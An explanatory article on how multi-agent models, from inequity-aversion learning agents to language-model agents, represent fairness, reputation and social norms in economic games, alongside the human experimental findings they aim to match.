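# How multi-agent AI models represent fairness norms, reputation and context

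## The games, the agents and what people do in them

Multi-agent models of fairness are computer models in which artificial agents divide money, share work or help one another. Part of each agent represents a person's sense of fairness. Most of the experiments behind these models come from behavioural economics, and most of the agents come from game theory and machine learning.

The smallest useful case is an agent with 10 dollars to split with a stranger. Suppose the stranger can refuse the split, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. An offer of 5 dollars will almost certainly go through, and an offer of 1 dollar may well not. Other facts change what the agent should offer even though the sum stays at 10 dollars. If the agent has a name for stinginess, the stranger may be quicker to refuse, and a generous offer may be worth making just to repair the agent's standing. If the stranger earned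 the 10 dollars, an even split can look mean. And if the stranger has no power to refuse, only the agent's own standards keep the offer above zero. An agent that attends to nothing but amounts of money will treat a stranger who earned the 10 dollars exactly like one who did not, and people don't do that. (Statistical fairness in classifiers is a separate subject, concerned with whether a program that sorts people, for loans or parole say, makes its errors evenly across groups.)

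Economists build such models to explain people. If a preference or learning rule reproduces what players do, it may explain why they do it. Engineers build them to design better software. *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) argues that programs that bid, bargain or draw up schedules alongside people may miss their goals if their designers assume that everyone cares only about money. Selfish agents can also do badly when they interact only with each other. The paper illustrates this with the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travellers separately report the value of lost luggage, up to 100 dollars. Both are paid the lower figure, but if the reports differ, the lower reporter gets 2 dollars more and the other gets 2 dollars less. Each traveller does best by reporting a dollar less than the other, so two perfectly selfish reasoners both end up reporting 2 dollars.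 People report close to 100 dollars and typically receive 90 or more.

### Four games and the selfish prediction

The selfish prediction for a game is what players would do if each cared only about their own money, knew that the others did too, and made no mistakes in reasoning. Four games recur throughout the literature.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder will take 1 dollar over nothing, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers only 1 dollar. In the standard example, given by Henrich (2000), the players have 20 dollars to split in whole dollars, the proposer keeps 19, and the responder always accepts.

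The game has many other Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone). For example, if the responder's strategy is to refuse anything below 5 dollars out of 10, the proposer does best to offer 5, and neither gains by changing. Working backwards rules out this pair of strategies, because a selfish responder who was offered 3 dollars would accept. Much of the modelling of fairness is about what would make the refusal credible, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, a shared norm or a reputation to protect.

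In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides the sum and the other cannot refuse the share. A selfish dictator keeps everything. Fear of rejection cannot explain a gift in this game, which is why experimenters like to run it alongside the ultimatum game.

In the donation game, a donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. A selfish donor never gives. Suppose *c* is 1, *b* is 3, and everyone gets one turn as donor and one as recipient. Each player ends with 2 if everyone gives and 0 if no one does, while a player who receives without giving ends with 3. The game is the natural one for studying reputation because the recipient cannot reciprocate, so any return to the donor has to come from third parties who learn what the donor did.

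In the public goods game, a whole group faces the same temptation. Ledyard (1993) describes a simple version in *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments. Four students get 5 dollars each and choose how much of it to seal in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among them. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the student who gave it, whatever the others do, so four selfish players contribute nothing and go home with 5 dollars each, although each would have gone home with 10 if they had all contributed everything.

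In general, with an endowment *E*, contributions *g* and a return *m* to each member for every unit in the pool, player *i* earns

$$\pi_i = E - g_i + m\sum_j g_j$$

The game is a dilemma when *m* is below 1 but *m* times the number of players is above 1, because contributing then lowers the individual's earnings and raises the group's total. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used groups of four with 20 tokens each and an *m* of 0.4. By their formula, four free riders earn 20 each and four full contributors earn 32 each. One free rider among three full contributors earns 44, and one full contributor among three free riders earns 8.

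### What people do

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Their proposers had between 4 and 10 German marks to divide and offered 36.7 per cent on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Modellers usually quote figures from *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004), which pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The mean offer was 40 per cent of the sum, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Henrich observed that the most common offer in industrial societies is an even split.

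Those two numbers are averages of average results, with each experiment in one place counted as a single data point. Few of the papers reported how widely individual offers varied. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent, among 21 participants in Peru dividing 160 dollars, to 51 per cent, among 11 in Japan dividing 50 dollars. The size of the sum explains little of this spread. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that going from the smallest stakes in their data to the largest, relative to national income per head, lowered the offered share by less than 6 percentage points, though it also made responders less willing to refuse. They found that responders' behaviour differed across regions of the world, but detected no such difference among proposers. Nearly two thirds of the results came from groups made up mainly of economics or business students.

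Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded studies that used hypothetical money and one in which players knew the name of the person they faced, so the 40 per cent figure describes strangers with no history, playing for cash. A model could match it exactly and still get wrong how people treat someone with a reputation for greed. The 16 per cent rejection rate has a further weakness as a target, because it depends on proposers as well as responders. Even responders with very high standards will reject nothing if every proposer offers half.

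The usual reference for the dictator game is Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 131 papers, which found that dictators gave away 28 per cent of the endowment on average. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, still uses that figure as the human benchmark. About 64 per cent of dictators gave something, so more than a third gave nothing, as the selfish prediction holds, and those who gave must have given roughly 44 per cent on average. An agent that always gave 28 per cent would therefore match the human mean but behave like very few of the people behind it.

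Comparing the dictator game with the ultimatum game also helps to separate two motives. Proposers in the ultimatum game may offer a decent share because they think it is right or because they expect a low offer to be rejected. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, average giving is about 12 percentage points lower but still far above zero. This suggests that both motives influence offers, though the comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of studies.

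In public goods games, people start about halfway between the selfish prediction and the best outcome for the group. Ledyard put typical contributions at 40 to 60 per cent of the endowment and found that they tend to fall when the same people play repeatedly. In an experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984), which Ledyard tabulates, average contributions fell from 51 per cent in the first round to 37 per cent in the tenth. The return made a large difference. When each member got back 0.3 of every unit in the pool, contributions fell from 43 to 17 per cent; when each got back 0.75, they fell only from 60 to 57. The pattern of starting near half and declining therefore describes games with a low return better than games with a high one. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2001), a meta-analysis covering 711 groups, likewise found that groups did better with a higher return, and also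 when members could talk, when the group stayed together and when the instructions put the game in a positive light.

James Andreoni showed in 1988 that contributions recover when the experimenter restarts the game. This is evidence against the idea that contributions fall because players slowly learn that free riding pays, since players who had learned this would have no reason to start giving again. Fischbacher and Gächter tested a different explanation on 140 students in Zurich. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three members, from 0 to 20 tokens, and a random draw decided which tables counted for real money. By this measure, 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 23 per cent were free riders, who give nothing whatever the others do. Another 12 per cent raised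 their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and the remaining 10 per cent fitted no pattern.

The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, stating each time what they expected the others to give. On average they gave somewhat less than they expected from others, then adjusted their expectations towards what they had just seen. These two tendencies are enough to make contributions fall. If four people each expect the others to give 10 tokens each and give 8 themselves, they all see 8, lower their expectation to perhaps 9, and give about 7 in the next round. Fischbacher and Gächter found in simulations that contributions decline like this even in a group with no free riders.

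The decline is therefore much harder for a modeller to reproduce than the starting level. An agent with a fixed degree of generosity can match a first-round contribution of half the endowment. To reproduce the decline for the reason that Fischbacher and Gächter give, an agent needs expectations about what others will contribute, a way of revising them, and a tendency to contribute slightly less than it expects from others. The donation game has no such simple benchmark. Researchers mostly use it to vary what donors know about recipients and measure how giving changes.

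### Four kinds of agent

The simplest agent follows a fixed strategy, a rule that its designer wrote and that does not change with experience. The rule might be "Accept any offer of at least 3 dollars", or it might be a formula that subtracts a penalty from the agent's payoff when the shares are unequal and picks the action with the highest score. Fixed strategies are easy to inspect, and researchers can use them to work out exactly what follows from a given idea of fairness. They cannot explain where that idea came from, because the designer wrote it into the rule.

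In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead of following a written rule, repeating the actions that earned it more reward. If a proposer dividing 10 dollars learns among responders who refuse anything under 4, an offer of 1 earns it nothing and an offer of 4 earns it 6, so it soon offers 4 without any notion of fairness. A responder that learns from money alone tends to stop refusing low offers, because accepting 1 dollar earns it 1 and refusing earns it nothing. Low offers then become profitable for the proposer. How a pair of such agents ends up behaving depends on how fast each learns, which partners it meets in training, and whether the designer rewards anything besides money.

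Strategies can also spread by imitation or selection, without any agent having to work out what to do. Each agent in a population has a simple strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common, either because other agents copy them or because successful agents leave more descendants. Modellers then ask whether the result is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which de Jong and colleagues describe as one that a small number of agents playing something else cannot displace. Refusing low offers does badly by this standard. If a few responders who accept anything join a population that refuses offers under 4 dollars, they earn as much as everyone else while every proposer offers 4 or more, and they earn more whenever an occasional offer is lower. Simple evolutionary models therefore produce neither fair offers nor refusals, and modellers who want to explain them have to add something,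 such as information about responders' past behaviour.

A language-model agent is a large language model that takes a description of the situation and writes back its choice. It also learns its strategy, but mostly from a huge amount of human text and not from playing the game. A designer can add context, such as the fact that the other player earned the money, by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions. With a fixed strategy, the designer must add a variable for that fact and decide how much it counts. However, the text the model learned from may include the experiments themselves, so an offer of 40 per cent may be based on the other player's likely reaction or may simply repeat a well-known result.

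Bin Tareaf tested twelve models on games with published human benchmarks, including a public goods game with the same group size, endowment and return that Fischbacher and Gächter used. For eight of the eleven models compared, first-round contributions were close enough to the human level to count as equivalent. No model matched what people contribute by the end of the game, when an agent has to respond to what the others have done. The models were openly available and ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

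## Fairness as a dislike of unequal outcomes

A responder who turns down 2 dollars out of 10 pays 2 dollars to leave the proposer with nothing. This is hard to explain if responders care only about money, and easy to explain if they also dislike ending up 6 dollars behind. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, wrote this dislike down as a formula, and designers of learning agents later borrowed it with few changes. In a game with *n* players, where player *i* earns $x_i$, the player's satisfaction with the outcome is

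$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

The first term is the player's own money. The second is a penalty for being behind. It is the sum of how far ahead each richer player is, divided by the number of other players (*n* − 1) and multiplied by a weight, alpha. The third is a penalty for being ahead, with its own weight, beta. Many writers call alpha the "envy" weight and beta the "guilt" weight. Dividing by *n* − 1 stops the penalties from growing just because the group is larger. If two players end up with 8 and 2 dollars, the poorer player values the outcome at 2 − 6 = −4 with an alpha of 1, and the richer player values it at 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 with a beta of 0.25.

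Fehr and Schmidt assumed that beta is never larger than alpha, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also kept beta between 0 and 1. At a beta of 0.5, a player who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. At a beta of 1, the player would be willing to burn a dollar to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. Alpha has no upper limit. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the richer player at least 1 + 1/alpha dollars, which is 2 dollars at an alpha of 1 and 1.25 dollars at an alpha of 4.

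### From the two weights to offers and refusals

Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game offers *s* out of a sum *M*, and *s* is less than half. The responder would end up behind by *M* − 2*s*, so accepting is worth *s* − α(*M* − 2*s*). Refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts when

$$s \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha M}{1+2\alpha}$$

When 10 dollars are divided, a responder with an alpha of 0.5 accepts any offer of at least 2.50 dollars. The lowest acceptable offer rises to 3.33 dollars with an alpha of 1 and to 4.00 dollars with an alpha of 2. It stays below 5 dollars however large alpha gets, so every responder accepts an even split. Responders also accept more than half, because when beta is below 1 their guilt about being ahead is always smaller than the money they gain.

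The proposer's choice depends on beta. A proposer who offers *s* keeps *M* − *s* and is ahead by *M* − 2*s*, so an accepted offer is worth

$$(M - s) - \beta(M - 2s) = (1-\beta)M + (2\beta - 1)s$$

Each extra dollar offered costs the proposer a dollar and narrows the gap by two dollars. If beta is above one half, the narrower gap is worth more to the proposer than the dollar, so the proposer offers an even split. If beta is below one half, the proposer offers the least the responder will accept. At exactly one half, the proposer is indifferent among all offers from that minimum to an even split. For example, a completely selfish proposer and one with a beta of 0.4 both offer 3.33 dollars to a responder with an alpha of 1.

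Real proposers don't know their responder's alpha, so Fehr and Schmidt chose a rough distribution of alphas to match the refusals that experimenters had observed: 30 per cent of people at 0, 30 per cent at 0.5, 30 per cent at 1 and 10 per cent at 4. A selfish proposer with 10 dollars then has four offers worth considering, assuming that an indifferent responder accepts.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
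|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.00 |
| 2.50 | 60% | 4.50 |
| 3.33 | 90% | 6.00 |
| 4.44 | 100% | 5.56 |

Even a proposer with no sense of fairness does best by offering a third of the sum. A proposer with a beta between about 0.24 and 0.5 prefers the safer offer of 4.44 out of 10, and one with a beta above 0.5 offers 5. About 40 per cent of real proposers offered an even split, so Fehr and Schmidt assigned 40 per cent of people a beta above 0.5.

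### The same weights in other games

Fehr and Schmidt had set the weights to fit the ultimatum game, so results from that game could not test the weights. They tested whether the same weights worked in other games, and called their test rather crude.

Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a market experiment in four countries in which nine proposers made competing offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within five or six rounds the responder was getting almost everything. The formula predicts this for any weights on envy (alpha) and guilt (beta), so the result doesn't show that the proposers had stopped caring about fairness. A proposer who loses the bidding ends up behind the responder and can't prevent it, so even a very envious or guilty one does better by bidding a little more and winning. The experiment supports the form of the model but is not evidence for any particular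 weights.

Outcomes in public goods games depend much more on the weights. For a player who has put in less than everyone else, contributing one more unit costs 1 − *m*, where *m* is the return to each member, and shrinks the player's lead over every other member by one unit. This is worth doing only if beta is above 1 − *m*. With four players and an *m* of 0.5, a single member below that threshold is enough to destroy cooperation, because the others won't accept being exploited. Only 2.56 per cent of randomly drawn groups would have all four members above it. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of people contributed nothing in the final round.

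When players can pay to punish each other after seeing the contributions, envious members have a reason to punish free riders, since this closes the gap in payoffs. The threat keeps selfish members contributing. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61 per cent of groups would contain the right mix of people to sustain full contributions. In the experiment they used for comparison, about 80 per cent of players contributed everything. The match is loose, partly because groups that can sustain cooperation may still fail to, but a model with only selfish players predicts no contributions with or without punishment.

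These comparisons all use final-round data where available. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that their model cannot explain how play changes from round to round, so it does not account for the gradual decline in public goods contributions.

### Agents that learn with a fairness penalty

The designer gives a learning agent this kind of fairness by rewarding it with *U* instead of money. The agent learns its strategy, but the designer sets alpha and beta.

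*Human-inspired computational fairness* (De Jong and Tuyls, 2010) applies the approach to open systems, which agents built by strangers can enter. A designer who controls every agent can tell them all to maximise some measure of the group's welfare, such as the product of everyone's earnings, but in an open system some agents may ignore the instruction or exploit those who follow it. De Jong and Tuyls therefore drew on how people respond to cheats, which is to punish them at some loss to themselves or refuse to deal with them. Each agent compares the *U* it gets from an interaction with what it would get by staying out. If staying out would have been better, the agent classes itself as exploited and may punish or withdraw.

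In their ultimatum game, each agent has a bell curve over the amounts it might demand. In every round, the agent compares the demand at the centre of the curve with another drawn at random from it, then shifts the centre towards whichever did better. When two agents together demanded more than there was to share, both earned 0. Every nearby demand also earned 0, so the comparison gave no direction for the shift, and de Jong and Tuyls had to add a rule that pushed demands down in such cases.

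When agents with an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.7 divided 100 units, they always settled on 50 each. When beta was 0.3, the responder got 27, the value given by the threshold formula (60 divided by 2.2). With three agents, the last one got 15.8, again the smallest share worth accepting. So the agents can find the predicted bargain without anyone calculating it for them. De Jong and Tuyls argued that such agents could do well against people by offering just enough to avoid refusal, if the designer can estimate the people's alphas and betas.

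Their public goods game tested more directly what happens when some agents start out uncooperative. Each agent played in pairs with its neighbours in a network. A third of the agents always contributed the maximum of 10 and punished anyone who gave less, a third started out contributing nothing, and a third started out contributing around 7. Only the last two groups could learn. For this game, de Jong and Tuyls replaced the full formula with the difference between the two players' earnings, so an agent was averse to earning less than the other player but not to earning more.

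The model also makes punishment more likely as the gap widens, for a reason specific to agents that learn by small adjustments. Suppose an agent contributes 2 and tries 3. If its neighbour punishes both contributions equally, contributing 3 leaves the agent worse off, so it goes back to 2. Punishing 3 less often than 2 makes the small increase worthwhile.

Average contributions rose to about 9. When agents could also cut a link to a stingy neighbour and connect to one of that neighbour's neighbours, contributions rose further, and the share of neighbouring pairs that settled on similar contributions increased from around 75 per cent to nearly 100. De Jong and Tuyls used link-cutting only together with punishment, because an agent that just loses partners gets no signal that its low contributions are the cause. The experiment only partly supports their claim about open systems, because the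 agents that began as free riders could learn from punishment, and none of them free-rode permanently or punished the cooperators in return.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In both of those games, an agent makes one decision and then sees everyone's earnings. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) applied the formula to small video games, where agents move around a grid, see only their surroundings and collect rewards at different times. It cited de Jong and Tuyls's model among earlier work limited to games without a changing state. Researchers have since adapted the two-sided penalty for agents that care about their reputation.

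Comparing rewards moment by moment makes no sense in such a game. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another eats one at step 12, they have done equally well, yet each would envy the other for an instant. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running score that fades over time,

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

where $r_i^t$ is the reward at step *t* and γλ is a number below 1. They put these scores in place of earnings inside the two penalties, and let every agent see everyone's score. If γλ were 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago would still count for about a third of an apple.

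Because the score fades over time, the weights also can't be compared directly with those for a one-off game. The paper's best results came with an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05. That beta gives only a small guilt penalty per step, but an agent that is one apple ahead incurs this penalty at every step until the lead fades. With γλ at 0.9, the total is about ten times beta, or half an apple.

Five agents played each game, and each could fire a beam that fined another agent. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for every apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. The game starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow. Each agent would rather eat while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip completely never recovers, so agents are tempted to eat too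 fast. Agents that learned only from their own apples did badly in both games.

Guilt helped a great deal in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleaned and the group collected far more apples. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, while envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents had it.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily an agent can learn to reduce its penalty. A guilty agent in Cleanup can reduce its lead by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others, and it soon learns this by trial and error. An envious agent can fine those who stay in the orchard, but a fine for eating doesn't make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, agents need to hold back from eating. Guilt doesn't reliably teach them this, because who is ahead keeps changing with the layout of the apples. Envy arises just when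 another agent is eating too fast, so the envious agent fines the fast eater immediately, and the fast eater learns to slow down.

The timing of the penalties matters because the orchard empties long after the greedy act, and learning agents are bad at connecting the two. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the penalties, and the benefits disappeared. This is fairly good evidence that the penalties work as an early warning and don't just make agents nicer.

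In Harvest, the group cooperated but lost a huge share of its gains to fines. In Cleanup, guilt produced cooperation only if nearly every agent had it, since selfish agents could easily exploit the guilty ones. Hughes and colleagues also had to choose which agents would be envious or guilty. They judged the results by apples collected, sustainability and equality, and did not compare the agents' choices with those of people playing the same games.

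### Gifts the formula cannot explain

In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the offer, so the formula predicts the split from the proposer's guilt alone. A dictator with a beta below one half gives nothing, and one with a beta above it gives exactly half. But in a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing, about 20 per cent gave half and the other 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt reported these figures and wrote that the data clearly refuted their prediction.

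Letting guilt grow faster than the gap fixes this. Suppose a player divides $10 and the penalty for being ahead by *d* dollars is *d*²/20. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, and an even split is also worth 5, but giving $2.50 is worth 7.50 − 1.25 = 6.25, more than any other gift. According to Fehr and Schmidt, curved penalties preserve the main results for the other games, but they make the algebra harder and require the modeler to choose a curve.

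Some people also give in ways that no penalty on inequality can explain, whatever the values of alpha and beta. In an experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, dictators chose between 400 for each player and a split of 375 for themselves and 750 for the other. About half chose the second option, giving up 25 and ending up with less than the other player. These dictators seem to have cared about the two players' total.

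Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 handbook chapter, *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, reviews such findings and gives two reasons for caution. The first is that the sacrifice was tiny, since each unit given up brought the other player 14. The second is that the results may depend on who took part. In a related three-player experiment, economics students chose the most equal division 26 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for other people. Charness and Rabin's participants also included a disproportionate number of economists. The chapter adds that dictator games are a poor basis for choosing between theories because their results vary widely with small changes in procedure. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to dictator results that favour inequity aversion.

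### Why the alternatives matter

A more basic problem is that the formula depends only on how much each player ends up with. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this with a "mini-ultimatum" game, in which the proposer has at most two offers to choose from. They kept one offer fixed, an 80–20 split in the proposer's favour, and changed the alternative. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, report that 44.4 per cent of responders refused the 80–20 split when the proposer could have offered an even split, 18 per cent when the proposer had no choice, and 8.9 per cent when the only alternative was even worse for the responder.

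Under the formula, all three refusal rates should be the same, because anyone with an alpha above one third refuses 2 dollars out of 10 regardless of what other offers the proposer could have made. With the spread of alphas that Fehr and Schmidt chose, 70 per cent would refuse in every version. Responders evidently consider what the proposer could have done instead, either because they read the choice as a sign of greed or because they are enforcing a shared norm. The learning agents described above can't take such alternatives into account. An envious agent in Harvest reacts the same way to a neighbour who grabbed the last apples and to one who had a luckier starting position.

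Rabin had already proposed a theory built on intentions. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from the observation that people give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and do both more readily when it is cheap. To measure kindness, take the best and worst payoffs that one player could have given the other, leaving out outcomes that are worse for everyone, and call the midpoint fair. Then

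$$\text{kindness} = \frac{\text{payoff given} - \text{fair payoff}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

Consider how this measure applies to an offer of 2 dollars in the 10-dollar mini-ultimatum game, assuming the proposer expects the responder to accept. If the proposer could offer either 2 or 5, the fair payoff is 3.50 and the kindness of offering 2 is −1.5/3 = −0.5. If the proposer could offer either 2 or 0, the fair payoff is 1 and the kindness is +0.5. If the proposer could only offer 2, the kindness is 0. Responders rejected the offer more often when its kindness was lower.

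Player *i* then maximises

$$U_i = x_i + \tilde f_j\,(1 + f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is *i*'s kindness to *j*, and $\tilde f_j$ is how kind *i* believes *j* is being. If *j* seems unkind, *i* gains by being unkind in return.

The model is complex because it depends on what players believe and expect. Rabin's example is a couple who would rather go out together than apart, though one prefers opera and the other boxing. Suppose the boxing fan goes to the boxing. The opera lover may see this as friendly enough if they think the boxing fan expected to meet there, but as spite if they think the boxing fan expected them to be at the opera. The act is the same in both cases, so a formula based only on actions and payoffs cannot distinguish them. Each player needs a belief about what the other will do and another about what the other expects them to do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which all these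 beliefs are correct.

Rabin's theory makes prediction difficult. When the stakes are small, it always allows one equilibrium in which both players are nice and another in which both are hostile, each sustained by the players' expectations. In the ultimatum game it even allows offers of more than half, which almost nobody makes. The theory covers only two-person games in which both players choose at the same time, and it gives odd results when applied to games in which one player moves first.

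Another problem is that the prediction depends on the unit of money, because the formula adds money to a kindness score that has no units. For the offer of 2 dollars when 5 was available, refusing has the lowest possible kindness score, −1, so the second term is 0 and refusing is worth 0. Accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the responder accepts. If the same money is measured in tens of dollars, accepting is worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the responder refuses.

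Intentions alone don't explain the rejection rates either, because 18 per cent of responders refused even when the proposer had no choice and so couldn't have been unkind. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher later combined both motives in one model, in which people dislike inequality even when nobody chose it, and dislike it more when somebody did. In the handbook chapter, Fehr and Schmidt accept that the combined model can fit the data better, but note that it is significantly more complex.

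Nicklisch and Wolff designed a game to separate the theories more cleanly. In an ordinary ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so the responder could be trying to restore equality or to take revenge. In their version, a responder who refuses keeps a fixed fraction of the offer and then sets the proposer's payoff freely. If the offer is 4 euros out of 12 and the fraction is a half, a responder who refuses gets 2 euros and can leave the proposer with anything from 0 to 10. A responder who dislikes inequality picks 2. Under most intention-based theories, a responder who thinks the offer unkind picks 0, because harsher punishment costs nothing extra.

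Of the 153 responders, 16 to 17 per cent behaved as inequity aversion predicts and 18 to 38 per cent as the usual intention-based theories predict, depending on the fraction. Fewer than 10 per cent were simply selfish. A large group punished in proportion, which neither kind of theory predicts. They left the proposer with more when the offer had been better, but generally not with an equal amount.

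### The case for keeping it simple

Fehr and Schmidt knew about the evidence on intentions in 1999 but deliberately left intentions out of their model because they wanted to analyse markets and groups, which Rabin's two-person theory could not handle. Their model has two parameters per person, and a single distribution of those parameters gives roughly the right results in bargaining, in competitive markets and in public goods games with and without punishment. By contrast, Nicklisch and Wolff repeat the economist Joel Sobel's complaint that intention-based models owe their success to their flexibility. A good fit is only weak evidence for a model if the modeller can choose new parameters for each experiment.

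Fehr and Schmidt also suggested that alpha and beta might stand in for a concern with intentions. When a proposer freely chooses a low offer, a responder who punishes the bad intention acts just like one who dislikes the inequality. This works as long as every offer is a deliberate choice, but Sally Blount found that responders would accept less from a random device than from a human proposer. Alpha would then have to differ between the two cases, and much of the model's appeal was that alpha didn't have to change with the circumstances.

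The defence is therefore strongest for the kind of experiment the model was built on, in which anonymous strangers get their roles at random and choose their offers freely. Fehr and Schmidt took an equal split as the fair outcome in such experiments because people who arrive as equals have no obvious grounds for any other division. When people don't arrive as equals, they left whom people compare themselves with and what they consider fair as empirical questions.

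## Fairness as a social norm

Fehr and Schmidt left open what people consider fair when they don't start as equals. People may judge fairness by the rule they expect each other to follow in that situation. In *A taste for fairness*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2005) argues that people who split money evenly are following such a rule, and that many would stop if they no longer expected others to follow it.

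A norm differs from a preference and from a convention. Someone who prefers equal shares wants them whatever other people do. A convention, such as using a particular sign language, gives each person a selfish reason to comply once others do, because nobody gains by signing in a way that no one understands. But a norm of contributing to a public good requires people to act against their own interest even when everyone else complies, since each person would still gain by free riding.

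In Bicchieri's definition, a rule such as splitting a windfall evenly is a social norm for a kind of situation if enough people know that it applies there and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). In a stronger version of the normative expectation, they also believe that others want them to comply and may punish them if they don't. People differ in how many others they consider enough. Because their preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it, if everyone willing to follow it expects the rest not to.

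### The norm as a formula

Bicchieri's formula starts with a player's money and subtracts a penalty for the harm done by breaking the norm:

$$U_i(a) = \pi_i(a) - k_i \max_{a_{-j}\in L_{-j}}\; \max_{m\neq j}\,\{\pi_m(a_{-j}, N_j(a_{-j})) - \pi_m(a),\; 0\}$$

Here *a* is the list of all players' choices, and $\pi_i(a)$ is what player *i* earns from them. Player *j* is anyone who may have broken the norm, and $a_{-j}$ is the list of the other players' choices. $L_{-j}$ is the set of other players' choices for which a norm applies to *j*, and $N_j(a_{-j})$ is the choice that the norm then requires of *j*. The difference inside the braces is how much more another player *m* would have earned if *j* had complied. The formula takes the largest such loss, or 0 if nobody lost anything, and multiplies it by $k_i$, player *i*'s sensitivity to the norm.

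The ultimatum game is much simpler. Suppose both players think the proposer ought to offer *N* out of a sum *M*, and the proposer offers a smaller amount, *s*. The responder has lost *N* − *s* compared with what the norm requires. An accepted offer is then worth *s* − *k*(*N* − *s*) to the responder and (*M* − *s*) − *k*(*N* − *s*) to the proposer, each with their own *k*. A refusal is worth 0 to both, so the responder accepts when

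$$s \;\ge\; \frac{kN}{1+k}$$

If a proposer offers 3 dollars out of 10, *N* is 5 and the responder's *k* is 2, accepting is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so the responder refuses. The lowest offer this responder would accept is 3.33 dollars. If the proposer did most of the work to earn the money, and both players therefore think 4 dollars is fair, accepting 3 dollars is worth 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. The same responder then accepts, even though their sensitivity to norms, *k*, hasn't changed. Each extra dollar offered costs the proposer a dollar and reduces the proposer's penalty by *k* dollars, so a proposer with a *k* above 1 offers *N*, and one with a *k* below 1 offers the least that the responder will accept.

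The formula can also turn a game in which acting selfishly is always the better choice into one in which it is better only if the other player is selfish too. Suppose two people choose at the same time whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3, and the norm requires giving to someone who gives. Both have a *k* of 0.5. If one gives, the other gets 2 by giving as well. Withholding would bring in 3 but leave the giver 3 worse off than the norm requires, so it is worth only 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If neither gives, nobody has broken the norm, and a player who gave alone would lose 1. Mutual giving and mutual withholding are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect of each other.

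When *N* is half the sum, Bicchieri's and Fehr and Schmidt's formulas give the same results for low offers, with *k* equal to twice alpha for a responder and twice beta for a proposer. Refusals in a plain ultimatum game therefore can't show whether responders dislike inequality or are enforcing a norm of equal division. But Bicchieri gives each person a single *k* for a given norm, so someone who refuses 3 dollars out of 10 as a responder must have a *k* above 1.5 and should offer an even split as a proposer. Fehr and Schmidt's separate alpha and beta allow for people who are envious but feel no guilt.

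The formula also shares a weakness with theirs. It predicts that a dictator with a *k* above 1 gives *N* and any other gives nothing, so it can explain the many dictators who give a little only if they have different ideas of what the norm requires. Bicchieri concedes that in both models only the fear of rejection leads people to offer slightly less than the fair amount instead of much less, and that a dictator game could easily refute this.

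### The case against stable fairness preferences

People give less as dictators than as proposers, and they accept offers from a computer that they would refuse from a person. Bicchieri argues that these findings conflict with what economists usually assume about fairness preferences, which is that people care only about the final division and that how much they care stays the same. Under those assumptions, people would treat the same amounts of money in the same way regardless of who made the offer, which role they had or how the choice came about. Bicchieri concludes that the preference must depend on something that differs between these cases, and that the best candidate is what people expect of each other.

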